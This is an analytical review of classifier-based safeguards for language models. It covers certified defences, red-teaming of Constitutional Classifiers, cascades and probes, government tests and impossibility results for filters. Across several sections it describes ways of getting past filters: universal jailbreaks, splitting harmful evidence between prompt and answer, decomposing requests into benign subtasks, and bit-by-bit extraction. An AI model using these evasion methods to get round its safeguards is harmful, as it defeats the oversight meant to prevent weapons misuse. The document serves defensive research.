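Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, defends against attackers who add text to a harmful prompt. In the simplest case, the attacker appends at most *d* tokens. The defence runs a predictor on the whole text, then on the text without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed *d* tokens. If the predictor flags any of these versions, the defence blocks the query.

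One of the versions is the original harmful prompt. If the predictor flags that prompt by itself, the defence also blocks it with any string of up to *d* tokens appended. The miss rate under any such attack is therefore no higher than the predictor's miss rate on plain prompts. The proof requires only that the predictor always gives the same text the same score.

This kind of certificate would cover the 20-token strings that Lee and colleagues used. LADE missed about 4% of the plain AdvBench requests, so with *d* = 20 it could miss no more than about 4% of those requests with such a string appended. At 34 milliseconds per check, the 21 checks would take about 0.7 seconds if run one after another. Lee and colleagues did not test this combination.

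The number of versions to check rises steeply if the attacker can put the extra tokens elsewhere. The table gives this number for a text of 120 tokens.

| Change the certificate covers | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 2,211 |
| Up to 3 tokens scattered anywhere | 288,101 |

Checking each extra version also adds a chance of a false alarm. With a false-positive rate of 0.5% per version and independent errors, 21 checks would flag 10% of benign queries. Versions of the same prompt resemble one another, so the real increase would probably be smaller. But erasing words can make a harmless question look dangerous, as when "How can I kill the weeds in my garden?" becomes "How can I kill the".

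Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against small changes anywhere in the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's well-known 2019 version for images adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and takes a vote. The larger the winning label's lead, the larger the change to the image that provably can't alter the result. Hu and colleagues modelled their score *h* on this work, which is why it is a difference between two label probabilities. But their filter does not add noise or take a vote, so *h* does not come with this guarantee.

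For text, the noise can consist of hiding tokens. Suppose each copy of a prompt shows every token with a probability of 10% and masks the rest, and the defence blocks the prompt if the predictor flags more than half of the copies. If an attacker replaces *r* tokens, a copy shows none of the replacements with a probability of 0.9ʳ. Such a copy looks exactly like a copy of the original prompt. The attack can therefore lower the share of flagged copies by at most

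1 − 0.9ʳ.

Replacing five tokens can lower the share of copies flagged by at most 41 percentage points. If the predictor flagged 95% of the copies of the original prompt, it will still flag at least 54% after the attack, and the defence will block the prompt. With seven tokens replaced, the share can drop by up to 52 points, so the defence is not guaranteed to block the prompt even if the predictor flagged every original copy.

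Masking more of the text would extend the guarantee to more tokens, but the predictor already has to recognise harm from about a tenth of the words. The defence estimates the share of copies the predictor flags by running it on many of them, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses by vote. Its guarantee depends on the assumption that an attack string stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed. An attacker could look for a string that still works after that many changes.

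None of these certificates covers an attacker who rewrites the whole request, because a paraphrase can replace every token. They also don't cover gradual multi-turn attacks, where the full harmful request may never appear in a single query. Rewriting is effective even when the attacker knows nothing about the predictor. In Lee and colleagues' static tests, PAIR's rewritten prompts got past LADE in 22% of cases, WildGuard in 45% and Llama Guard 4 in 70%.

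## What has red-teaming of deployed classifier systems found?

Skilled red-teamers have broken most of the deployed classifier systems that have published test results, but doing so now takes them many hours instead of minutes. The best-documented case is Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic trains to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has published two versions and tested both mainly against universal jailbreaks.

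A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets detailed harmful answers to nearly all the questions in a field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focused on these jailbreaks in *Constitutional Classifiers* because a novice trying to build a weapon would need reliable help with many steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

### How Anthropic trained the first version

Training starts from a constitution, a set of rules listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid helping someone purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The developers have these examples translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, and a language model generates further attacks. They add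 harmless questions from contractors to limit false alarms. If a new threat appears, they can edit the rules and generate new data instead of collecting examples by hand.

The first version has two classifiers, both adapted from Claude models. The input classifier reads only the prompt. The output classifier reads only the answer and updates its score after every token, so the system can stop an answer partway. Its training label describes the whole answer, however, and it has to predict that label from the part written so far. The loss therefore adds up the cross-entropy at every position:

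*L* = *λL*(next token) + Σₜ CE(*y*, *p*ₜ)

Here *y* is the label of the whole answer and *p*ₜ is the score after *t* tokens. The first term is the usual loss for predicting text, weighted by *λ*, which keeps the network from drifting too far from what it learned as a language model.

At the start of training, *p*ₜ is the score at position *t* alone. Over the first three quarters of training, it gradually becomes the running maximum, which is the highest score up to that position. If the scores at the first three positions are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, the running maximum is 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7. The running maximum matches how the classifier works in use, because once the system has stopped an answer, a lower score later makes no difference.

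### Human red-teaming of the prototype

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to a bounty programme with rewards of up to $15,000, and 183 actively participated over two months. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They knew the system's general design and tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high for relevant detail as the average answer from a model without safeguards.

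None of the 113 submitted reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five. Passing on a single question was much easier. More than 30 reports got a passing answer to the easiest question, and four got one to the hardest.

Some of these successes were weaker than they look because, in the best reports, participants mostly exploited the grading. They either reworded a question until it was nearly innocuous or got long answers that matched more of the grader's checklist. One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak because a software error had released up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the answer, an error that testing the classifier alone would not have found.

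The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, far too much for a product. The red-teaming result therefore provides little evidence about how a filter with an acceptable false-positive rate would perform.

Sharma and colleagues tested several configurations of the system on a random tenth of the red-teamers' queries. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model without safety training, 14% with safety training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. Most of the queries failed even on the model without safety training, probably because the red-teamers had changed their meaning. The two classifiers stopped about 96% of the attacks that would have worked on the safety-trained model.

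### The automated test of the updated system

Anthropic's headline figure, a fall in jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, comes from a different system. That system used classifiers adapted from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons, and it guarded a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test involved no human red-teamers. The developers generated prompts by combining known jailbreak techniques with new ones designed to get past classifiers, and all the prompts targeted the same ten questions.

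Anthropic's February 2025 summary gives the result for 10,000 generated prompts. The paper gives it for held-out jailbreaks, a subset of 5,681 prompts made with techniques absent from the training data. In both cases, the developers had removed prompts that couldn't get a harmful answer even from an unrestricted model, which helps explain the high starting rate.

If every prompt that jailbroke the guarded model would also have jailbroken the unguarded one, the classifiers let through about 5% (4.4/86) of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The attacks were static, and even for static attacks the result may slightly overstate the classifiers' performance, because Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds to catch as many of their jailbreak prompts as possible within fixed limits on false alarms.

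The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which is small enough to be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%.

### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a classifier-guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and its 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it across more than 300,000 chats. Four participants passed all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It later attributed the universal jailbreak to a "bug bounty program", which presumably means this challenge, since the bounty programme for the prototype found no universal jailbreak.

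The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and fix the weakness they had found. But a real attacker could keep trying for longer than a week.

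### Why the classifier has to read both sides

Reconstruction and output obfuscation attacks got past the separate classifiers by dividing the evidence between prompt and answer, so that neither looked harmful alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that such attacks also make the model less capable. Two of the attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. An attacker would therefore get more wrong answers, but the gap between the two results suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

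The exchange classifier, which reads the input and the answer together, needed no special training because the existing input classifier also worked well when given both.

### How the cascade saves computation

The exchange classifier was expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier in front of it. This arrangement is called a cascade. The first classifier costs about a third as much to run as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. If running the second classifier on everything costs 1, the cascade costs

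1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43,

and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. In the final system, the first stage is the nearly free probe, which escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055, an eighth of 0.43.

A cascade can also add misses, because the second stage never receives what the first stage lets through. If the first stage misses a share *m*₁ of harmful exchanges and the second misses a share *m*₂ of those it receives, the cascade misses

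*m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁)*m*₂.

If the two stages missed 2% and 5% of the attacks they saw, the cascade would miss 6.9% in total. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first classifier's threshold so that it escalated the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming. They describe OpenAI's 2025 systems as cascades too, but say the first stage checks only for dangerous topics, such as biology, and not for jailbreaks.

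### How the probe scores an unfinished answer

The probe has the same difficulty as the first output classifier because it scores each part of an exchange but is trained on a single label for the whole. Suppose half of the exchanges with the same harmless opening later turn harmful. Ordinary training would push the opening's score towards 0.5, making the opening look suspicious.

To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues first average the probe's logits over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token can't raise an alarm. They then weight the loss at each position *t* by

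*w*ₜ = e^(*z*ₜ/*τ*) / Σₛ e^(*z*ₛ/*τ*),

where *z*ₜ is the averaged logit and *τ* is a constant, set to 1 in their experiments. For an exchange with only two positions and logits of −3 and 3, the weights are 0.2% and 99.8%. A low score for a harmless opening therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, even if the exchange ends badly. A confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

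When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines its logit with the larger classifier's:

*z*(final) = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier)

If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the combined logit is −0.25, or a score of 0.44. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the larger classifier's scores agreed less closely with the probe's than with those of a second, smaller classifier. Fewer attacks got past the combination than past either part alone, but these attacks were static, and Cunningham and colleagues tuned the weights for this comparison on the test data. The probe alone also flagged more harmless scientific questions.

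### Results for the four systems

Cunningham and colleagues paid red-teamers to attack four systems in turn. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. As before, an answer was sufficiently detailed if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Relative computation | Refusals on real traffic |
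|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The table explains why two abstracts of the paper give different figures for the "production-grade" system. In one abstract, the system uses 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier and refuses 0.036% of traffic. In the conference proceedings abstract, it uses 40 times less compute and refuses 0.05%. The first abstract describes the cascade of two classifiers, since 150/27.8 is 5.4. The second describes the final system with the probe, since 150/3.5 is about 43.

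The final system uses much less compute than the cascade but refuses slightly more traffic. Anthropic reports that it adds roughly 1% to computation on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic and that its refusal rate is 87% lower than the original classifiers'. The 87% figure compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38-point increase from 2025, which was measured with a different set of rules and a sample of only 5,000 conversations. The final system's rate is about a third lower than that of the separate classifiers in the table.

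Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the separate classifiers were universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours to find. The exchange classifier had one universal jailbreak, found after 100 hours. Within the bounty programme, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the cascade or for the final system, which red-teamers attacked for an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort, so the programme's results alone would have overstated the cascade's safety.

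The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. If every query had the same small chance of revealing a vulnerability in either the separate classifiers or the exchange classifier, a gap this large in the exchange classifier's favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. The final system's one vulnerability in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the rate measured for the separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the test before running it on the cascade, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward to $35,000 and giving red-teamers sample questions with grading criteria.

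The evidence for lower compute use is much stronger than the evidence for greater robustness. The case for the exchange classifier rests partly on its design, which gives it information that the separate classifiers lacked.

### What "no universal jailbreak found" leaves open

The rate of 0.005 per thousand is the number of successful methods per thousand queries, including failed experiments and early drafts, so it is not a miss rate. Calculating a miss rate requires the number of harmful queries and the number of those that the classifier did not flag, and Cunningham and colleagues published neither. The table would also omit a method that fully answered only five of the eight questions.

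The two measures can give very different results. Red-teaming of the prototype found no universal jailbreak but produced more than 30 passing reports for one question. Sharma and colleagues also describe a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a ten-step project. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A system could therefore answer most single questions in detail and still rarely provide a complete set of answers. In practice, an attacker can retry failed steps, which raises the chance of getting a complete set.

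The absence of a universal jailbreak is relevant evidence for a weapon that takes many difficult steps to build, but when a single answer is enough to cause harm, an operator needs to know what fraction of individual harmful queries the classifier misses.

### Anthropic's reports on newer models

Anthropic has continued to use separate classifiers with its 2026 models. Its launch post for Claude Fable 5 describes classifiers that detect misuse, including jailbreak attempts, and stop the main model from responding. The security company NeuralTrust describes Claude Opus 5's safeguards against cyberattacks as another cascade, with a probe on all traffic followed by a trained language model.

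False alarms have been a recurring problem in cybersecurity, where legitimate work resembles an attack. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* that a new classifier flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that classifier triggers on the FrontierBench benchmark fell from 42% to 5% with little change in measures of robustness. If that holds more generally, many of the earlier blocks did little for security.

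The system card also states that Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Like the absence of universal jailbreaks, this does not give a miss rate. Anthropic's risk report lists classifiers as one of several safeguards, along with offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty and rapid response to new attacks.

### Tests by outsiders

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), both government bodies, tested successive versions of the classifiers with far more access than an ordinary attacker has. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they received unprotected models, internal documents and the classifiers' scores. They found several universal jailbreaks. One exposed a weakness that a patch would not have fixed, so Anthropic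 restructured the safeguards. Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts or the success rates. It later reported that CAISI's researchers considered Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but that is Anthropic's account of their view.

UK AISI has also tested OpenAI's safeguards. Davies writes in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team found attacks on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and worked with OpenAI to fix the vulnerabilities. According to Computer Weekly, by December 2025 the institute had found a way past every system it had tested. But the time its red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

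In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and defeated an OpenAI input classifier.

The broadest outside comparison is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). They work with FAR.AI, a research organisation that had also red-teamed some of Anthropic's classifiers. In June and July 2026, they tested complete commercial systems on 360 harmful requests in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They generated 1,000 random combinations from 67 known jailbreak techniques, and an expert chose 500 more. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one field.

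| System | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The differences are far too large to be due to chance, so an attacker blocked by one company's system may succeed easily with another's. The test does not show how much classifiers contributed to the differences, because Timm and colleagues counted only harmful answers from whole systems, and a model's own refusals also prevent such answers.

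Finding no universal combinations in a random sample of 1,000 is compatible with up to 0.3% of all combinations being universal. Timm and colleagues estimate that there are more than 100 million valid combinations, so hundreds of thousands could still be universal. The test also excluded adaptive methods, including the one from UK AISI, and attackers may do better with those.

Each combination had to succeed on at least four of eight initial requests in a field to be tested further in that field. A jailbreak that worked on 30% of requests would almost never have reached the final count, although an attacker who needed only one answer could still use it.

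The automatic graders also undercounted successful jailbreaks. In a check against human labels, they missed 23.6% of successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. At those rates, a combination that actually succeeded on 95% of requests would score about 73% on average, just below the cut-off for a universal jailbreak.

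## Could any filter in front of a model catch every harmful query?

A filter that also has to let ordinary users through almost certainly can't catch every harmful query. It may have too little computing power to work out what a prompt will make the model do. A user may split a harmful project into queries that are each harmless, and two people may send the same query for opposite reasons. Researchers have used each of these problems to argue against relying on filters, but none of their arguments gives the miss rate of a particular filter.

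### Filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, argue that for some language models no efficient prompt filter can tell harmful prompts from benign ones. Their main theorem, which they restate in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), starts from any sufficiently varied source of benign prompts. For each such source, there is a language model and a way of writing harmful prompts for it such that:

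- the harmful prompts get harmful answers from that model, and
- no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish them from the benign prompts.

A filter that can't distinguish these harmful prompts from benign ones flags both at almost the same rate. If it flags 0.5% of the benign prompts, it also flags about 0.5% of the harmful ones and misses the other 99.5%.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles and one-way functions exist. Time-lock puzzles are quick to create but take a long chain of calculations to solve, and one-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Neither assumption has been proven, but cryptographers routinely make assumptions of this kind.

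The gap in computing power is essential because the model can do a calculation that the filter can't. If the model takes *t* steps, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than *t*^*ε* steps, where *ε* is a constant between 0 and 1. If *ε* is ½ and the model takes a trillion steps, the theorem rules out only filters that take far fewer than a million. It does not rule out a filter with a tenth of the model's computing power. Ball and colleagues nevertheless conclude that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. They may be right, but proving it would require a stronger assumption about how hard the puzzles are.

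Ball and colleagues also designed the model in the theorem specifically for the proof. It has a hidden mode that benign prompts almost never trigger, so ordinary testing would not reveal it. In the 2025 version, they concede that this behaviour may be contrived. They consider one such model enough because an outside body may have to filter a model without seeing its internals, and would need a filter that works for every model. A regulator therefore has good reason not to expect a guarantee. But a developer can't use the theorem to work out how often a filter misses harmful queries to a model already in use.

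Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) extends the result to "any filter-based alignment system". This is too broad, because the main theorem does not cover filters that are about as powerful as the model or that can read its internals. Quanta also describes a later attack, inspired by the theorem, that got forbidden answers from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Quanta attributes the attack's success to weak filters, but Ball and colleagues describe it as defeating safeguards inside the models, so it is unclear what the attack shows about separate filters.

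Ball and colleagues' tests don't isolate the effect of computing power either. On 1,097 published jailbreak prompts, Llama Guard 2 missed 34% and a small version of ShieldGemma missed 79%. But Llama Guard 2, with 8 billion parameters, is larger than two of the three models it was protecting, so its size can't explain its misses for those two.

### More computing power, or more to read

An operator could give the filter as much computing power as the model, which would roughly double the computation for each query. Ball and colleagues object that someone would then have to make the filter itself safe, and that the operator could use such a capable filter instead of the model. The second objection is weaker, because a network trained only to score prompts may be unable to write useful answers.

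Two further theorems cover cases where the model and the attacker cooperate, using either a shared secret key or a public key belonging to the model. In these cases, no filter that runs in any realistic amount of time can detect the harmful prompts. This would matter for a model that someone had deliberately sabotaged, but it does not describe an ordinary jailbreak well.

A cascade would not reduce the computation a powerful filter needs here, because its lightweight first stage could not identify which prompts to escalate. A probe might do better if it keeps reading the model's activations while the model works on its answer, since that model performs the long calculation. The theorem does not apply to such a probe, but Kramár and colleagues' results on reworded requests showed that probes can still be unreliable.

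A classifier that reads the whole exchange does not have to predict from the prompt how the model will respond. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are trivial to build when harm in an answer is easy to recognise. Their second main result concerns harm that appears only later, as when a business plan subtly recommends dropping clients with certain characteristics. They prove that a model can exist whose harmful answers of this kind no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. A classifier that reads the exchange also cannot decide until the model has started answering.

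A filter that reads only the answer is riskier. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider a user who can have the model disguise its answer in a way the filter does not know. Any text might then be a disguised version of a forbidden one. If the filter must treat a disguised text like the original, it has to permit everything or nothing. The proof assumes the model can carry out any disguise accurately. In the 2024 version, *Position*, they acknowledge that the proof does not apply to filters that read the input and output together.

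Glukhov and colleagues also use Rice's theorem (1953) to show that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is permitted. A perfect filter for requests involving code is therefore impossible in theory. They point out that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. The theorem also guarantees only that some programs defeat each filter, and attackers may not be able to find them reliably.

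### Harm that no single query contains

Another argument by Glukhov and colleagues would apply even to a filter that judged every single query perfectly. They argue that a user can combine permitted answers into a forbidden one, under three conditions:

- The forbidden result consists of parts that the filter permits one at a time.
- The user can request the parts separately, so that no filter sees them together.
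- The user knows which parts to request and how they fit together.

The paper's example is malicious software, whose individual functions often have ordinary uses, so a user can request them separately. The 2024 version adds that the user can spread the requests over several accounts or over models from different companies.

The third condition limits the argument. Every forbidden text is made of permitted letters, but no one can assemble the text from letters without already knowing it. The danger therefore depends on how much the user learns from the parts, which Glukhov and colleagues say has to be assessed case by case.

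Later work supports the first condition. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) introduces a set of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, which a language model divided into an average of six subtasks each. Three recent guard models, including Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, labelled about 97% of the subtasks benign when given each one without its context. The subtasks were meant to be harmless by themselves, so this is not a miss rate in the usual sense. If each subtask were flagged independently, a guard would still flag at least one of six about 17% of the time. But it would flag people with legitimate reasons for the same requests just as often.

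*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) describes how answers to harmless-looking questions can help someone answer a forbidden one. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) measured how much this helps compared with asking the forbidden question directly, and found a modest gain for questions about cyberattacks and a larger one for biology. The attacker needed no jailbreak, because the model had no reason to refuse any of the individual questions.

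The natural response is to keep a record of earlier queries. Multi-turn detectors do this within one conversation, but to connect separate conversations, an operator has to store and compare each user's history. Storing it reduces users' privacy and creates records that could leak. A longer history also contains more innocent queries that happen to look harmful together, so the operator would have to set the threshold for whole accounts and measure false alarms per account.

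A company's records also cover only what people do on its own service. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) tested attackers who combined a weak model with a more capable one, asking the capable model only for harmless work. On tasks such as writing malicious scripts, the combinations succeeded more often than the capable model alone. The capable model's operator would see only the harmless requests, however long it kept them. Companies could share records, but that would reduce users' privacy further.

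### The same words for opposite purposes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* that sometimes even a complete history doesn't reveal the user's purpose. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment, can have the same text as an ordinary work email. The malicious part is the web page or file, which the model never receives. Similarly, they argue that most of the questions asked by someone planning a biological weapons attack would be about general biology.

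A filter that sees only the text of a query cannot distinguish between people who send the same text for different purposes. Suppose 1,000 people make an identical request for a persuasive email and ten of them are fraudsters. However much computing power it has, a predictor gives every request the same score, so it can either block them all, with 990 false alarms, or pass them all, with ten misses. A perfectly calibrated predictor would give a score of 0.01. Blocking them all would do less harm only if a miss were more than 99 times as harmful as a false alarm.

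For some requests, blocking everyone is acceptable. A model can't check whether the person in a requested nude image has consented, and many developers refuse all such images, but few people would accept a chatbot that refused to write any email. Narayanan and Kapoor also make exceptions for content that is harmful no matter who requests it, such as child sexual abuse material, which a filter can block without information about the purpose. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a short reply to their essay, objects to blanket statements and argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. Because Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, the two positions are closer than their titles suggest.

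Test sets can understate how many harmful queries a filter would miss. *Intent Laundering* (2026) argues that safety datasets are full of phrases that make bad intent obvious, such as "without getting caught", which real attackers rarely use. A predictor can do well on these datasets by recognising such phrases, but it could then miss a much larger share of queries from attackers who don't reveal their purpose.

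### Information from outside the text

If a query's text does not reveal its purpose, an operator needs other evidence. Users can describe their job or project in the chat, but they can also make it up. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) therefore proposes checking users' identity or credentials. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories, and a classifier would detect when an answer fell into one. Moderately risky material might require an identity check, and the riskiest a biosafety certificate.

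If users need credentials to get answers on sensitive topics, the classifier only has to recognise a query's topic, which is usually visible in the text, and not its purpose. Checking credentials also makes it harder for an attacker to combine answers, because they would need credentials to get the sensitive parts. It would not help if those parts were too useful to restrict. A classifier weaker than the model could still miss the topic, and a verified user could still have bad intentions.

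The proposal is untested, but Wybitul estimates that an identity check would cost under $2 per user, paid once. He also estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries, or 8,500 on the hypothetical day with a million queries. This is 17 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's final system, but a user who passes the check can continue. The less visible drawbacks are that the company can link sensitive questions to real people, that this information could leak, and that researchers in countries without the required certificates could lose access.

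Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to put most defences where an attack takes effect, for example by using email scanners to block malicious links. They also recommend reviewing accounts afterwards. An investigator may have hundreds of queries, and sometimes evidence of an actual attack, so intent is much easier to judge than it is from one query. The review can lead to a suspended account or a prosecution, but it may come too late to prevent the first harm. Such a review is impossible when people run an open model on their own computers.

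The table shows how far each reply answers each argument.

| Reply | Filter weaker than the model | Combined answers | Hidden intent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More computing power | Yes, unless model and attacker cooperate | No | No | Up to about double the computation |
| Reading the exchange | Yes, if the answer is recognisably harmful | Only within one conversation | Rarely | The model has to start answering first |
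| Keeping state across sessions | No | Partly, within one service | Partly, if the history reveals a purpose | Privacy and false alarms about whole accounts |
| Verifying users | No | Partly, if the parts are restricted | Partly | Privacy, inconvenience and unequal access |

### What an incomplete filter can still do

A filter can be very useful even if it provably fails in the worst case. Glukhov and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a user can extract any text through an output filter that permits only two answers, because each answer can convey one bit. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 queries. The attack would also require the model to follow complicated instructions without error and any input filter to let them through. The output filter would still have turned one query into thousands, so the operator could notice the unusual traffic or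 limit the number of queries.

This extra work matters more if attackers have to repeat it for each new goal. Dividing a harmful project into innocent questions takes new work each time, but someone who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse or publish it. The hours that red-teamers now need to find one therefore protect a system only until others learn the method. An operator who relies on a filter to make attacks harder also has to find and block successful jailbreaks quickly.
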